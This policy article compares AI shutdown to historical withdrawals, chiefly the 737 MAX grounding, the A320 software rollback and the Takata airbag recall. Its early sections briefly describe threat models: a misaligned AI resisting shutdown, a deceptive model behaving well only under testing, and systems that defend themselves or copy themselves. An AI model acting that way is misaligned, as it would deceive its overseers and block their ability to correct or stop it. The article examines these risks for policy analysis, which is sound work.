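# Recalls of widely integrated technologies as precedents for withdrawing AI systems

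## What withdrawing a technology means, and why it is asked of AI

Withdrawing a technology means taking it out of use after its release. Governments and companies have withdrawn aircraft, car parts, fuels, refrigerants and software, sometimes after millions of people had come to rely on them. Policymakers now ask whether they could do the same with an artificial intelligence (AI) system that proved dangerous. In 2023, officials at the British foreign ministry asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether they could simply unplug AI if it became too dangerous.

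The question has reached US legislators. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji et al., 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes several proposals that would require an emergency shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch". *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) connects public worry to a run of "rogue" AI incidents in the summer of 2026. It cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted AI development paused.

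A kill switch covers only the start of a withdrawal. Such switches are standard equipment in refineries and chemical plants, where they halt a process when conditions become hazardous, and the plant restarts after the repair. A withdrawal may have to last for months or be permanent, and throughout that time the system's former users need a fallback, such as an older version, a rival product or human work.

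### Recall, grounding, phase-out and rollback

Withdrawals take several forms. In a recall, the maker takes back, repairs or disables units that users already have, as carmakers did with tens of millions of airbags from the Japanese supplier Takata. A grounding bars a type of aircraft from flying until it meets certain conditions. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. In a phase-out, limits on sale or use are lowered in stages over years, which is how governments took lead out of petrol. A rollback returns users to an earlier version that is known to work. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update made the model flatter users excessively.

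These forms of withdrawal overlap. The 737 MAX flew again once Boeing had changed its software, so the grounding was in effect a way to enforce a repair. But each form has different requirements. A grounding works if operators stop flying. A recall works only if someone can find each unit. A phase-out mainly affects new sales and can leave many existing units in use. A rollback requires that someone kept the old version and that everything built since still works with it.

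Which of these is possible for an AI model depends first on where the model runs. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output, and anyone who has them can run the model. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and users reach it over a network. An open-weight model has weights that its developer has published, so anyone can keep and run a copy.

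A hosted model is in effect one unit to withdraw, or a handful where cloud partners also hold the weights. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer can restrict such a model after release by blocking particular users, limiting how often anyone may call it, filtering its outputs, prohibiting high-stakes uses or, at the extreme, removing it from the market. The physical act of withdrawal may be trivial. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, who compares a local cutoff to unplugging a cable but thinks a global one would be almost impossible.

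O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their scheme because nobody could enforce most of its restrictions on them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), weights cannot be recalled after release, because people can download them, modify them, share them and run them on their own machines. There is also no register of downloaded weights like the ones aviation authorities keep for airliners, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how hard it is to tell how far open models have spread or what people do with them. A developer can slow the spread by no longer offering the file, but this does not remove existing copies.

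### Entrenchment and the Collingridge dilemma

A hosted model that its developer could stop in a minute may still be hard to give up, because other people's work depends on it. Entrenchment is the degree to which other activities depend on a technology, so that removing it would itself cause harm. The idea is central to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, explain that technologies come to depend on each other once they have spread, and that an entrenched technology then keeps to its existing path.

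This leads to what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people could change it cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, habits and other technologies have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a political explanation for why change is hard at this later stage. The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across many people. So by the time regulators are ready to act, the technology already has a constituency that wants to keep it.

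AI fits the early half of the dilemma rather well. O'Brien and colleagues argue that testing before release will miss some dangers, partly because users keep finding ways to get more out of a released model, for instance by giving it tools or building it into software that acts on its own. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well during it. The harm could therefore become known only after many other companies have built the model into their products. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025), a position paper on regulation, raises the same worry about AI in critical infrastructure.

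The late half of Collingridge's dilemma is less clear-cut. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) recounts that he expected this cost to be high where a technology has long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, and that he examined nuclear power and the American space shuttle among other cases. The data centres and supply chains behind AI models fit this description, but a single model hardly does, given that developers replace their own models within months. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes these long-lived and expensive assets as a source of inertia. The difficulty of withdrawal therefore seems to depend heavily on what exactly is to be withdrawn. If a regulator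 removes one model, the data centres remain and can run a substitute that works well enough for users to accept. If a regulator tried to remove large AI models in general, the data centres would become stranded investments, and their owners would fight to keep them in use.

Collingridge did not intend the dilemma as a law, though people often quote it as one. The same book proposes ways around it, such as keeping several technical options alive instead of relying on one, and preferring technologies in which mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. Liebert and Schmidt note that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and "late", which makes the claim hard to test. Parson thinks history plainly refutes the strongest version. Industrial countries did clean up their cars, although they began only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road.

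Parson instead considers knowledge and control separately, since one can be strong where the other is weak. In civil aviation, the causes of rare disasters are hard to work out in advance, but control is good because competent organisations operate highly standardised machines and nearly everyone accepts the need for strict rules. With CFCs, the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, scientists had to discover a new mechanism of harm when the chemicals were already in large-scale use, which hindered both knowledge and control. Parson lists AI in another group, technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities and rules tend to miss their target. An order against "AI" would have this problem, though an order against a named model would mostly avoid it.

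### What makes a system hard to unplug

Sourbut's reply to the British officials became a list of six properties that make a system hard to unplug. A system may gain power faster than anyone can react (rapidity), or its growing power or harmful aims may go unnoticed (imperceptibility). It may have so many redundant parts that disabling one does not stop it (robustness). Other things that people value may depend on it (dependence). It may be able to fight back (defence), which for Sourbut includes using propaganda and legal protection as well as weapons and hacking. It may also copy itself or grow (expansionism). Each property comes in degrees, and enough of any one can make a system hard to unplug.

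Discussions of shutting down AI often start with the system's motives. A capable system will tend to do better at almost any task if nobody switches it off, so a misaligned system, one pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend, might resist. Sourbut separates the question of whether a system would resist from the mechanics of unplugging it. This distinction matters most for dependence, because people can come to depend on a system that has no motives and very little intelligence.

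Suppose a city has run its ambulance dispatch for ten years on a simple program. The program has no aims, and it cannot detect that engineers have found a fault in it and are discussing its removal. But the dispatchers who knew the streets have retired, and nobody has practised the old procedure. People may die tonight if the city switches the program off, or later, when the fault shows itself, if the city leaves it running. The program is hard to remove only because the city has lost the ability to dispatch ambulances itself, and that obstacle would be the same if the program were more intelligent.

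Sourbut compares such systems to institutions that are "too big to fail" and distinguishes two effects of the damage that removal would do. First, the damage is a reason against removal, even for an impartial person. Second, it falls on particular people, who then have a reason to oppose the decision, so it is no longer obvious who "we" are in the question "can we unplug it?". Agreement is harder to reach when the danger is less certain. Sourbut expected dependence to cause the first practical difficulties with AI, and thought emotional attachment to AI companions might obstruct a shutdown as much as economic need.

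In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose model turns out to be powering both a campaign to destabilise a small country and a network of agents stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company cuts the number of requests each customer may make per hour, but exempts safety-critical customers approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy firms. Even in this example of the method working as intended, the restriction does not reach the customers who could least do without the model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on fallbacks with such customers before anything goes wrong.

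The developer has its own reasons to hesitate. Vermeer told Hall that developers have an incentive not to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown hurts competitiveness and disrupts operations. O'Brien and colleagues add that a company that pulls its model as a precaution may lose ground to less careful rivals.

A firm can depend on AI without depending on a particular supplier's model. If it could move its work to another model next week, losing its current one would cause little disruption. The claim that "we can just shut it down" is no longer a real option may therefore be true of AI as a whole but false for most individual systems.

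### Six questions to ask of any withdrawal

Older technologies offer useful evidence here because they come close to isolating dependence. An airbag cannot conceal its intentions, and petrol does not copy itself. Where their withdrawal was slow or costly, the explanation has to lie in how many units there were, how much people needed them and who stood to lose. Six questions bring this out:

1. Who could order the withdrawal? For AI the answer is unsettled. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that chips, data centres, networks and software may each have a different owner with the technical power to cut something off, and that this owner need not be the model's developer. The broader the cut, the more bystanders it affects.
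2. How many units were there, and could anyone find them?
3. What was the substitute, and was it ready when the order came?
4. How clear was the harm at the moment of decision? Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, reminded Hall that people would have to decide when a shutdown is warranted, possibly before they have all the information.
5. Who bore the cost? The maker, the users and the public may each pay a part, and whoever expects to pay most has the strongest reason to delay.
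6. How long did it take? The delay between the first good evidence and the order can be far longer than the delay between the order and the last unit, and the two have different causes.

The main historical cases differ in kind, which limits how directly they can be compared. The airliner groundings and the Takata recall were repairs, and people continued to use airliners and airbags once the faulty part was fixed. Leaded petrol and CFCs were phased out entirely, and other products had to replace them. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 began with a faulty update to a security program on millions of computers, and the company withdrew a file that was only hours old. Its customers depended heavily on the program but not on the update. A dangerous AI model could resemble any of these, depending on whether its developer can correct the fault, whether an earlier version is free of it, or whether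 the danger is inseparable from what makes the model useful.

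## Grounding aircraft: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A320

Airliners are probably among the easiest machines to withdraw. Each has a registration and a known operator, and needs a regulator's approval to carry passengers, which the regulator can suspend within hours. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, in March 2019, airlines had only 387 of them, and regulators grounded them in about three days. But the first crash had happened more than four months earlier, and after the grounding Boeing needed another 20 months to make the type fit to fly again in the United States. In November 2025, Airbus and its regulators took little more than a weekend to deal with a fault in about 6,000 A320-family jets.

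### How MCAS caused two crashes

Boeing designed the MAX as a more fuel-efficient successor to earlier 737s. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing wanted airlines' existing 737 pilots to fly the new model with little extra training, so it added a flight-control program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the MAX feel like its predecessor. MCAS lowers the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

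The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, later reviewed the design in detail. According to FAA (2020), one bad sensor could set off this sequence:

1. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used the signal from only one. That sensor wrongly reports that the nose is much too high.
2. MCAS responds by tilting the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. The pilots press a switch that tilts the stabiliser back. When they release the switch, MCAS resets, and five seconds later it pushes the nose down again.
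4. Each MCAS command moves the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position at the time. After several commands the stabiliser is so far out of place that the pilots can no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the control column.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated a replacement sensor on the aircraft and that nobody had noticed the error. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

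The Lion Air pilots had not heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the FAA's agreement. The cockpit message meant to warn them that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. The committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or its customers about the session.

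### Why the FAA first relied on pilots

The FAA acted quickly after the Lion Air crash but did not ground the aircraft. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the accident, it issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. The directive required crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser began to move by itself, but it did not name MCAS. The FAA regarded the directive as an interim measure and told Boeing to correct the software.

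The FAA thought instructions would be enough in large part because a runaway stabiliser is a familiar emergency. Pilots learn to switch off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and to turn it by hand. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, defended this reasoning at a hearing that December, recorded in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). He said every pilot learns the procedure, and that flight-recorder and maintenance data from the Lion Air aircraft had pointed to problems with the crew's performance and the aircraft's upkeep. He argued that the accident would not have happened if any of those had gone differently.

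Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, took the same view in an interview with the committee's staff. They asked whether discoveries made after the first crash, including MCAS's dependence on a single sensor, had raised serious concerns. Bahrami said they had not, because the design assumed that pilots would intervene. In February 2019, the FAA was still describing the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

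Officials also expected a software fix soon. In November 2018, a Boeing representative told the American Airlines pilots' union that it might take about six weeks. An instruction to pilots cost airlines almost nothing, while a grounding would have taken a new and popular aircraft out of service, so it must have seemed reasonable to keep the aircraft flying during a short wait for the fix.

Dickson said at the hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause of the accident when it analysed the risk. In later written answers, he said that by the time of the November directive the agency had already decided that the permanent remedy was a design change to MCAS. The investigators' final report was still a year away, but the FAA knew which system it had to fix, so it cannot easily say that it did not know the cause.

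### The forecast of 15 crashes

On 3 December 2018, the FAA completed a numerical estimate of what would happen if nobody fixed MCAS, using a standard procedure called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. The procedure essentially multiplies the expected number of times a fault will occur by the chance that an occurrence ends in an accident, and then by the number of people who would die.

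The FAA's estimate was 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the death toll as 2,921, or about 190 people per accident. The FAA assumed that each crash would kill everyone on board and a few people on the ground, and that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly when MCAS misfired. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts the fleet's service life at about 45 years, while the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure uses 30, which would mean one fatal crash roughly every two years.

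These numbers were very high for aviation. Under the FAA's procedure, a fleet risk above 0.02 requires at least an airworthiness directive. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said at the hearing that no other certified airliner had such a forecast, and asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX as soon as it had the result. Dickson conceded that the risk was unacceptable but pointed out that the FAA had already begun to act on it.

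Unlike DeFazio, the FAA was using the analysis to help determine how quickly Boeing should have to fix MCAS, Dickson said (FlightGlobal, 2019). The forecast of 15 crashes assumed that MCAS would never be fixed, whereas the FAA expected a fix by July 2019, about seven months away. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that the timetable for the new software was consistent with both.

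A rough calculation shows why seven months could have seemed tolerable. It is an illustration and was not part of the FAA's analysis:

- If 4,800 aircraft fly for 45 years, they accumulate 216,000 aircraft-years. Dividing 15.4 accidents by that figure gives about 0.00007 accidents per aircraft per year.
- If 387 aircraft fly for seven months, they accumulate about 226 aircraft-years.
- Multiplying the two gives 0.016, a chance of about 1.6% that another aircraft would crash before the fix arrived.

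The answer is about 2.4% with a life of 30 years instead of 45. Both figures are somewhat too low, because a real fleet would build up gradually and spend fewer years in the air, but the corrected figures would still be a few per cent. The next crash came 14 weeks after the analysis.

One crash does not prove that a forecast of a few per cent was wrong, but there was already reason to doubt the FAA's assumption that 99 in 100 crews would recover if MCAS misfired. DeFazio pointed out that MCAS had misfired on two flights before the FAA did its analysis. The crew recovered on one, in Indonesia, and crashed on the other, a success rate of one in two. If half of all crews failed, the risk would be 50 times higher, and the same calculation would give a chance of roughly 55% to 70% of another crash within seven months. Two flights are far too few to establish the true rate, and the FAA had since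 sent pilots instructions, but the forecast depended heavily on a success rate that nobody had measured.

Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he had arrived at such an input for a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots how often crews would fail to handle a particular fault. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable middle figure. He said the method takes a qualitative judgement "and makes it look quantitative".

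Congress had a panel of the US National Academies of Sciences examine the method, and the panel reached a similar conclusion. It recommended that the FAA account for uncertainty in its inputs, collect data on how crews actually perform and have independent reviewers check important analyses. The panel found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. It could not examine the MAX analysis because the FAA declined to discuss it.

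The risk also grew while the FAA waited. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes, expanding the fleet by more than half before the fault was fixed. The FAA could have let the existing aircraft fly and held back new ones until the software was ready. That would have been much cheaper than a grounding and limited how many people were exposed to the fault.

### Three days in March 2019

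Regulators in China and Indonesia grounded the MAX on Monday 11 March, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. On Tuesday, Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain, France, Germany and Ireland followed, among others, and the European Union's aviation agency then closed the whole EU to the aircraft. Airlines in Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and several other countries had also stopped flying it. Canada issued its order on Wednesday 13 March, and the FAA followed a few hours later, at 3 p.m.

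Until then the FAA had publicly defended the aircraft. On Monday it told foreign regulators that it had no data to draw conclusions from. At 6:10 on Tuesday evening its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said a review of the available data showed no systemic problem and gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

Some FAA engineers disagreed. That same Tuesday, one of them drafted a preliminary analysis that put the risk at more than 13 times the agency's guideline, according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* adds that engineers had suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, and that the estimate did not go through managerial review because detailed flight data were lacking. The December analysis had implied a risk of only a few per cent over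 a period more than three times as long.

Both accounts draw on a 2023 report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, which is more favorable to the FAA than the headlines suggest. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* explains that the inspector general read officials' emails from those days and found that they supported the FAA's claim that it had been waiting for better data. The first flight data, which arrived on Monday, were too coarse to compare with the detailed record from Lion Air. Early information about how the crew had configured the aircraft suggested that MCAS might not have been involved.

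The missing evidence arrived on Wednesday morning. Boeing called Bahrami and other officials and showed them overlaid traces of the two flights. Investigators at the crash site had also found a part showing that the wing flaps were retracted, and MCAS operates only when they are. Bahrami then went to Elwell's office and said that the FAA had to ground the fleet.

The other regulators had no better evidence than the FAA, and most had less. They acted because two nearly new aircraft of one type had crashed shortly after take-off within five months, whereas the FAA wanted data that linked the two accidents. The other regulators' choice looks better even without hindsight, because the risk of a third crash was far worse than a few days of needlessly cancelled flights.

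The FAA grounded the MAX with an Emergency Order of Prohibition, which applied to MAX aircraft operated by US airlines and any others in US territory. Regulators elsewhere could close their own airspace to the MAX without permission from the FAA or Boeing, so it could be grounded across most of the world while the FAA, which had certified it, still called it safe.

### Twenty months on the ground

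The order stayed in force until 18 November 2020. Boeing at first changed only MCAS. Matthew Kiefer, an Air Force engineer on an independent board that reviewed the work, described the main changes at the 2019 hearing. The new software compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and disables the system that includes MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also limits how far the automatic system can push the nose down. According to the FAA, MCAS now activates only once each time the sensors detect a high angle of attack, so crews no longer have to counter repeated commands.

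The work expanded when a wider review found a very unlikely failure of the flight control computer that would still have required pilots to react in time. Boeing changed the software so that the aircraft's two flight control computers check each other. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), initial tests to verify the new arrangement ended in November 2019, and the final evaluation ended in August 2020. Auditors twice examined how Boeing had developed the software, and the certification flights took place in the summer of 2020.

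Some of the changes had nothing to do with MCAS. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists new routing for the wires that control the stabiliser, because the original routing did not fully meet the agency's rules on keeping wires apart. Boeing also made the sensor-disagreement warning work on every aircraft, and revised or added eight emergency procedures. Pilots needed new training, which regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe tested with crews of varied experience. Before an aircraft could return to service, its airline had to install the changes, test the sensors and fly the aircraft without passengers.

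The FAA put more than 40 staff on the review full time and spent over 60,000 hours on it. It handled every approval related to MCAS itself, though it would normally have delegated much of that work to Boeing. The US grounding lasted 20 months, which is the figure commonly cited, but other regulators made their own assessments. Brazil cleared the MAX within days of the FAA, Canada and the EU did so in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

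2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded after* puts the cost to Boeing at more than $20 billion. Boeing compensated airlines, stored hundreds of finished aircraft it could not deliver, and stopped production for several months in 2020.

Airlines coped with the grounding mainly because the MAX was new. It had entered service in May 2017, and the 59 airlines that flew it had fewer than seven each on average. They cancelled flights, leased other aircraft and kept older 737s for longer than planned. Their pilots could go straight back to those older 737s because Boeing had designed the MAX to need little retraining, the same goal that had led to MCAS.

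The COVID-19 pandemic then removed much of the remaining pressure. From March 2020 airlines were parking aircraft they had no passengers for, so the last eight months of the grounding cost them far less than the first twelve. The case is good evidence that regulators can withdraw a product early in its life, when its predecessor is still in use. It is much weaker evidence that they can withdraw an entrenched product, such as the previous generation of 737s, of which airlines had thousands.

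### The A320 rollback of November 2025

The Airbus A320 family was entrenched, with more than 11,000 aircraft in service. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. Several people were injured, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Airbus traced the event to a computer that helps control pitch and roll, and concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data.

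On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to correct about 6,000 aircraft, and the EU's aviation agency made the correction compulsory with an emergency directive. Airlines had until the end of the next day, after which an uncorrected aircraft could not carry passengers. Technicians corrected most of the aircraft by rolling the software back to its previous version, which took two or three hours per aircraft. Some older jets needed new hardware and had to wait longer. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

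The disruption was short, but it fell on the busy Thanksgiving weekend in the United States, and some airlines elsewhere cancelled dozens of flights. Colombia's Avianca, which said the fault affected most of its fleet, stopped selling tickets for travel over the following days. Airlines bore much of the cost, but the fix took only a few hours per aircraft, so they had little reason to fight the order.

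### Why one took 20 months and the other days

The number of aircraft does not explain the difference, since the A320 withdrawal was faster but involved about 15 times as many aircraft as the 737 MAX grounding. In both cases, regulators knew where each aircraft was, and airlines had trained technicians and a legal duty to comply. Under those conditions, a larger fleet mostly means that more technicians do the same short job at the same time.

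Airbus had an earlier version of its software that regulators had approved and airlines had flown, but Boeing had no such version of MCAS to return to, because the MAX had entered service with the faulty design. Boeing could not simply delete MCAS either. In November 2019 an official at Canada's regulator suggested in an email that MCAS "has to go", although the regulator said this was not necessarily its position. The FAA explained in written answers to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that Boeing had included MCAS partly to meet airworthiness requirements. Without it, Boeing would have had to show that the aircraft met them in some other way.

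Boeing had to develop a new fix, and regulators had to make sure it was safe. By then 346 people had died, and regulators had learned that Boeing had withheld information and that the FAA had already misjudged the risk once. They were therefore bound to look beyond the original fault, and each further problem they found added months. The Airbus fault was narrower and had killed no one, and regulators still trusted the company's account of the cause.

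Airbus's remedy also required that the A320's computers could still accept the old software. A faulty update can prevent that, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

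## The Takata airbag recall

The Takata recall covers about 67 million airbags in more than 42 million US vehicles, according to Consumer Reports' *Takata Airbag Recall*. Most of those vehicles belong to private owners, and no federal regulator can make an owner bring a car in for repair. By contrast, regulators could ground the 737 MAX in three days because a few dozen airlines operated it and had to obey. Carmakers began the Takata recalls in 2008, and about 6 million of the airbags were still on the road in mid-2026. By then the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, had confirmed that exploding Takata airbags had killed 28 people in the United States. At least 400 more had reported injuries.

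### Why the airbags explode

An airbag has to fill within a few hundredths of a second, so it carries its own source of gas. This source, the inflator, is a metal canister of propellant that ignites in a crash. Takata used ammonium nitrate as the propellant, and most of the recalled inflators had no drying agent to protect it from moisture.

The propellant breaks down over years of exposure to heat, humidity and temperature swings. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2018) describes the compound as becoming more porous and volatile. Porous propellant has more surface to burn, so it releases gas too quickly. The pressure can then burst the canister and send metal fragments into the driver or passenger, even in a minor collision.

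A new inflator of this kind normally works, but it becomes more dangerous with age, at a rate that depends on the climate where the car has been kept. NHTSA could therefore rank cars by risk and deal with the riskiest first, but the airbags left until last became more dangerous in the meantime.

NHTSA advised owners not to disable their airbags in the meantime, because the vast majority would still work as intended. An airline could park a 737 MAX and fly an older aircraft, but for most drivers the only immediate alternative was driving without an airbag, which was on average more dangerous than driving with a defective one.

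### From scattered recalls to one order

Carmakers buy inflators from a small number of specialist suppliers, and Takata was among the largest. Its inflators went into vehicles from 19 manufacturers under 34 brands, ranging from the Honda Civic to several Ferraris. Much of the US car fleet therefore had the same chemical defect. Takata also deceived carmakers about the safety of its airbags, and pleaded guilty to doing so in 2017.

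The early recalls were piecemeal. Honda recalled some cars in 2008 and more in 2009 and 2011. In June 2014 it began a "safety improvement campaign" for some passenger airbags, which became a formal recall only that November. By October 2015 the recalls covered 23.4 million airbags, and dealers had replaced 22.5% of them, according to *Takata Recall Update* (Mays, 2015).

On 3 November 2015 NHTSA brought the recalls together under a consent order, a binding settlement with Takata. Takata would pay $70 million, and another $130 million if it broke its commitments. It would stop making inflators with the risky propellant, ammonium nitrate, and recall all those already on the road unless it could prove they were safe or explain why they ruptured. This last term mattered most because it put the burden of proof on Takata, so NHTSA no longer had to wait for each type of inflator to injure someone.

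The settlement also provided for an independent monitor, John Buretta, to help NHTSA oversee the carmakers. NHTSA's *The State of the Takata Recalls* (2017) describes the programme the agency set up alongside the settlement to coordinate the repairs and send parts to the riskiest cars first. NHTSA eventually sorted the vehicles into 12 priority groups, mostly by age and climate. In May 2016, for example, the recall extended to cars of model year 2011 and older in hot, humid states such as Florida, but only to model year 2004 and older in cool ones such as Maine. Carmakers had to have enough parts for the first group by March 2016 and for the last by September 2020.

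Because the recall was phased, Fiat Chrysler, Mitsubishi, Toyota and Volkswagen were still selling some new cars in mid-2016 with inflators that they would have to recall by 2018. General Motors argued for four years that its version of the inflator was different enough to be safe. NHTSA rejected the argument in November 2020 and added 5.9 million trucks and sport utility vehicles to the recall.

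Takata could not pay for the full recall. Its criminal penalty included $850 million in restitution to carmakers, but it filed for bankruptcy in June 2017. Owners lost time and were inconvenienced, but carmakers had to provide the repairs free of charge, however much they recovered from Takata.

### What "completed" means

In October 2015, about 18 million airbags were waiting for repair. Buretta counted 16.7 million three years later. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020) gives 15.9 million for January 2020. Figures in Buretta's December 2020 report of the same title imply about 17 million that month, including those in the General Motors vehicles. Dealers had repaired tens of millions of airbags by then, but the recall had grown about as fast as they made repairs.

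Repairs slowed as the easy cases ran out. Dealers made 7.5 million repairs in 2019. At that rate, repairing all 67 million airbags would have taken just under nine years (67 ÷ 7.5 = 8.9), from November 2015 to late 2024. Consumer Reports gives NHTSA's latest figure as 91% repaired, or about 61 million airbags, up from about 50 million in December 2020. The average over that period was 2 million a year.

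Some of those 2 million were never repaired. A recall's completion rate is the share of units repaired or otherwise accounted for. NHTSA lets carmakers take a vehicle off the list of outstanding repairs if it has been scrapped, exported or stolen, or is in too poor a state to repair. Since 2022, carmakers have also been able to apply to remove vehicles whose owners have refused the repair or never answered, and these may still be on the road with their original airbags.

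This probably explains why published rates differ so much. CarPro's *Takata Airbag Updates and Recall Guide* (2025) cites NHTSA data showing that 69% of the airbags had been repaired, 22 percentage points below the figure in Consumer Reports. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a study for Congress, reports that up to 30% of Takata vehicles were classed as unreachable. If such vehicles account for the whole gap, about 15 million airbags were removed from the count without being repaired, many of them presumably in cars that no longer exist.

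CARFAX, which sells vehicle histories, counts cars instead of airbags. It found 6.4 million unrepaired vehicles in May 2024 (CollisionWeek, *CARFAX Reports 6.4 Million Vehicles Need Takata Airbags Replaced*, 2024), 5.7 million in April 2025 (Carrier Management, 2025) and 4.8 million by July 2026. The latest count is roughly consistent with NHTSA's 6 million airbags, since many cars have two, but not with the 98% repair rate that Samilton (2026) attributes to NHTSA in *New Stellantis "do not drive" recall makes clear Takata air bags are*. That rate would leave fewer than a million cars unrepaired.

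Scrapping also accounts for part of the fall in CARFAX's numbers. Dealership Guy cites CARFAX's estimate that owners scrap 4.5% of vehicles each year. At that rate, owners would have scrapped about 320,000 of the 5.7 million vehicles by July 2026, roughly a third of the total decline. The true share is probably higher because these cars are old. Getting the last few million airbags off the road therefore depends partly on the cars wearing out.

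### Scarce parts and second recalls

For the first few years, many owners who wanted a repair could not get one. An inflator has to fit the airbag assembly of a particular model, so suppliers could not use a part made for one car in another. In October 2015, three of Takata's competitors, Autoliv, Daicel and ZF-TRW, were already making 70% of the inflators in Takata's replacement kits, but an NHTSA official said it would take more than six months for enough parts to become available.

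Some owners received a new Takata inflator of the same type as the old one. NHTSA argued that a new inflator, which had not yet absorbed years of moisture, was much safer than the one it replaced. The reasoning was sound, but each car repaired this way had to be recalled again, and its owner had to make a second trip to the dealer. According to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020), carmakers were due to recall the last of these temporary inflators by January 2020.

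In February 2021 Ford recalled more than 154,000 vehicles because dealers might have fitted them with obsolete Takata inflators that were still in stock. The vehicles had needed new airbags after a crash or theft.

### Finding the owners

Once parts became plentiful, the difficulty was finding the cars and persuading their owners to get them repaired. Buretta found that earlier recalls of older cars typically levelled off with about 60% of the cars repaired. Carmakers must send owners a letter by first-class post, and they usually take the address from state registration records. This works well for a nearly new car, because the first owner still takes it to the dealer for servicing. NHTSA puts the usual completion rate for cars up to three years old at about 87%.

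Older cars are often resold, which can make their current owners hard to find. Canvassers for the monitor visited owners of older cars in Houston and South Florida and found that nearly half of the registration records did not identify the right owner. In four-fifths of these cases the owner had sold the car, and in the rest the owner had moved. Federal law forbids dealers to sell new cars with open recalls. It also forbids rental companies to sell used ones, but other dealers can. In June 2018 an exploding airbag fatally injured an Arizona driver who had bought a 2002 Honda Civic less than three months earlier.

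Recall notices sent to the correct address sometimes failed to get a car repaired. In February 2022 an exploding airbag killed the driver of a 2002 Honda Accord in Kentucky. Honda had recalled the car in 2011 and had tried more than 300 times to reach its owner, who had bought it in 2008, Insurance Journal reported. In at least two other deaths the driver was not the registered owner, so Honda's warnings had gone to someone else. In one of those cases, Honda had made more than 100 attempts at contact.

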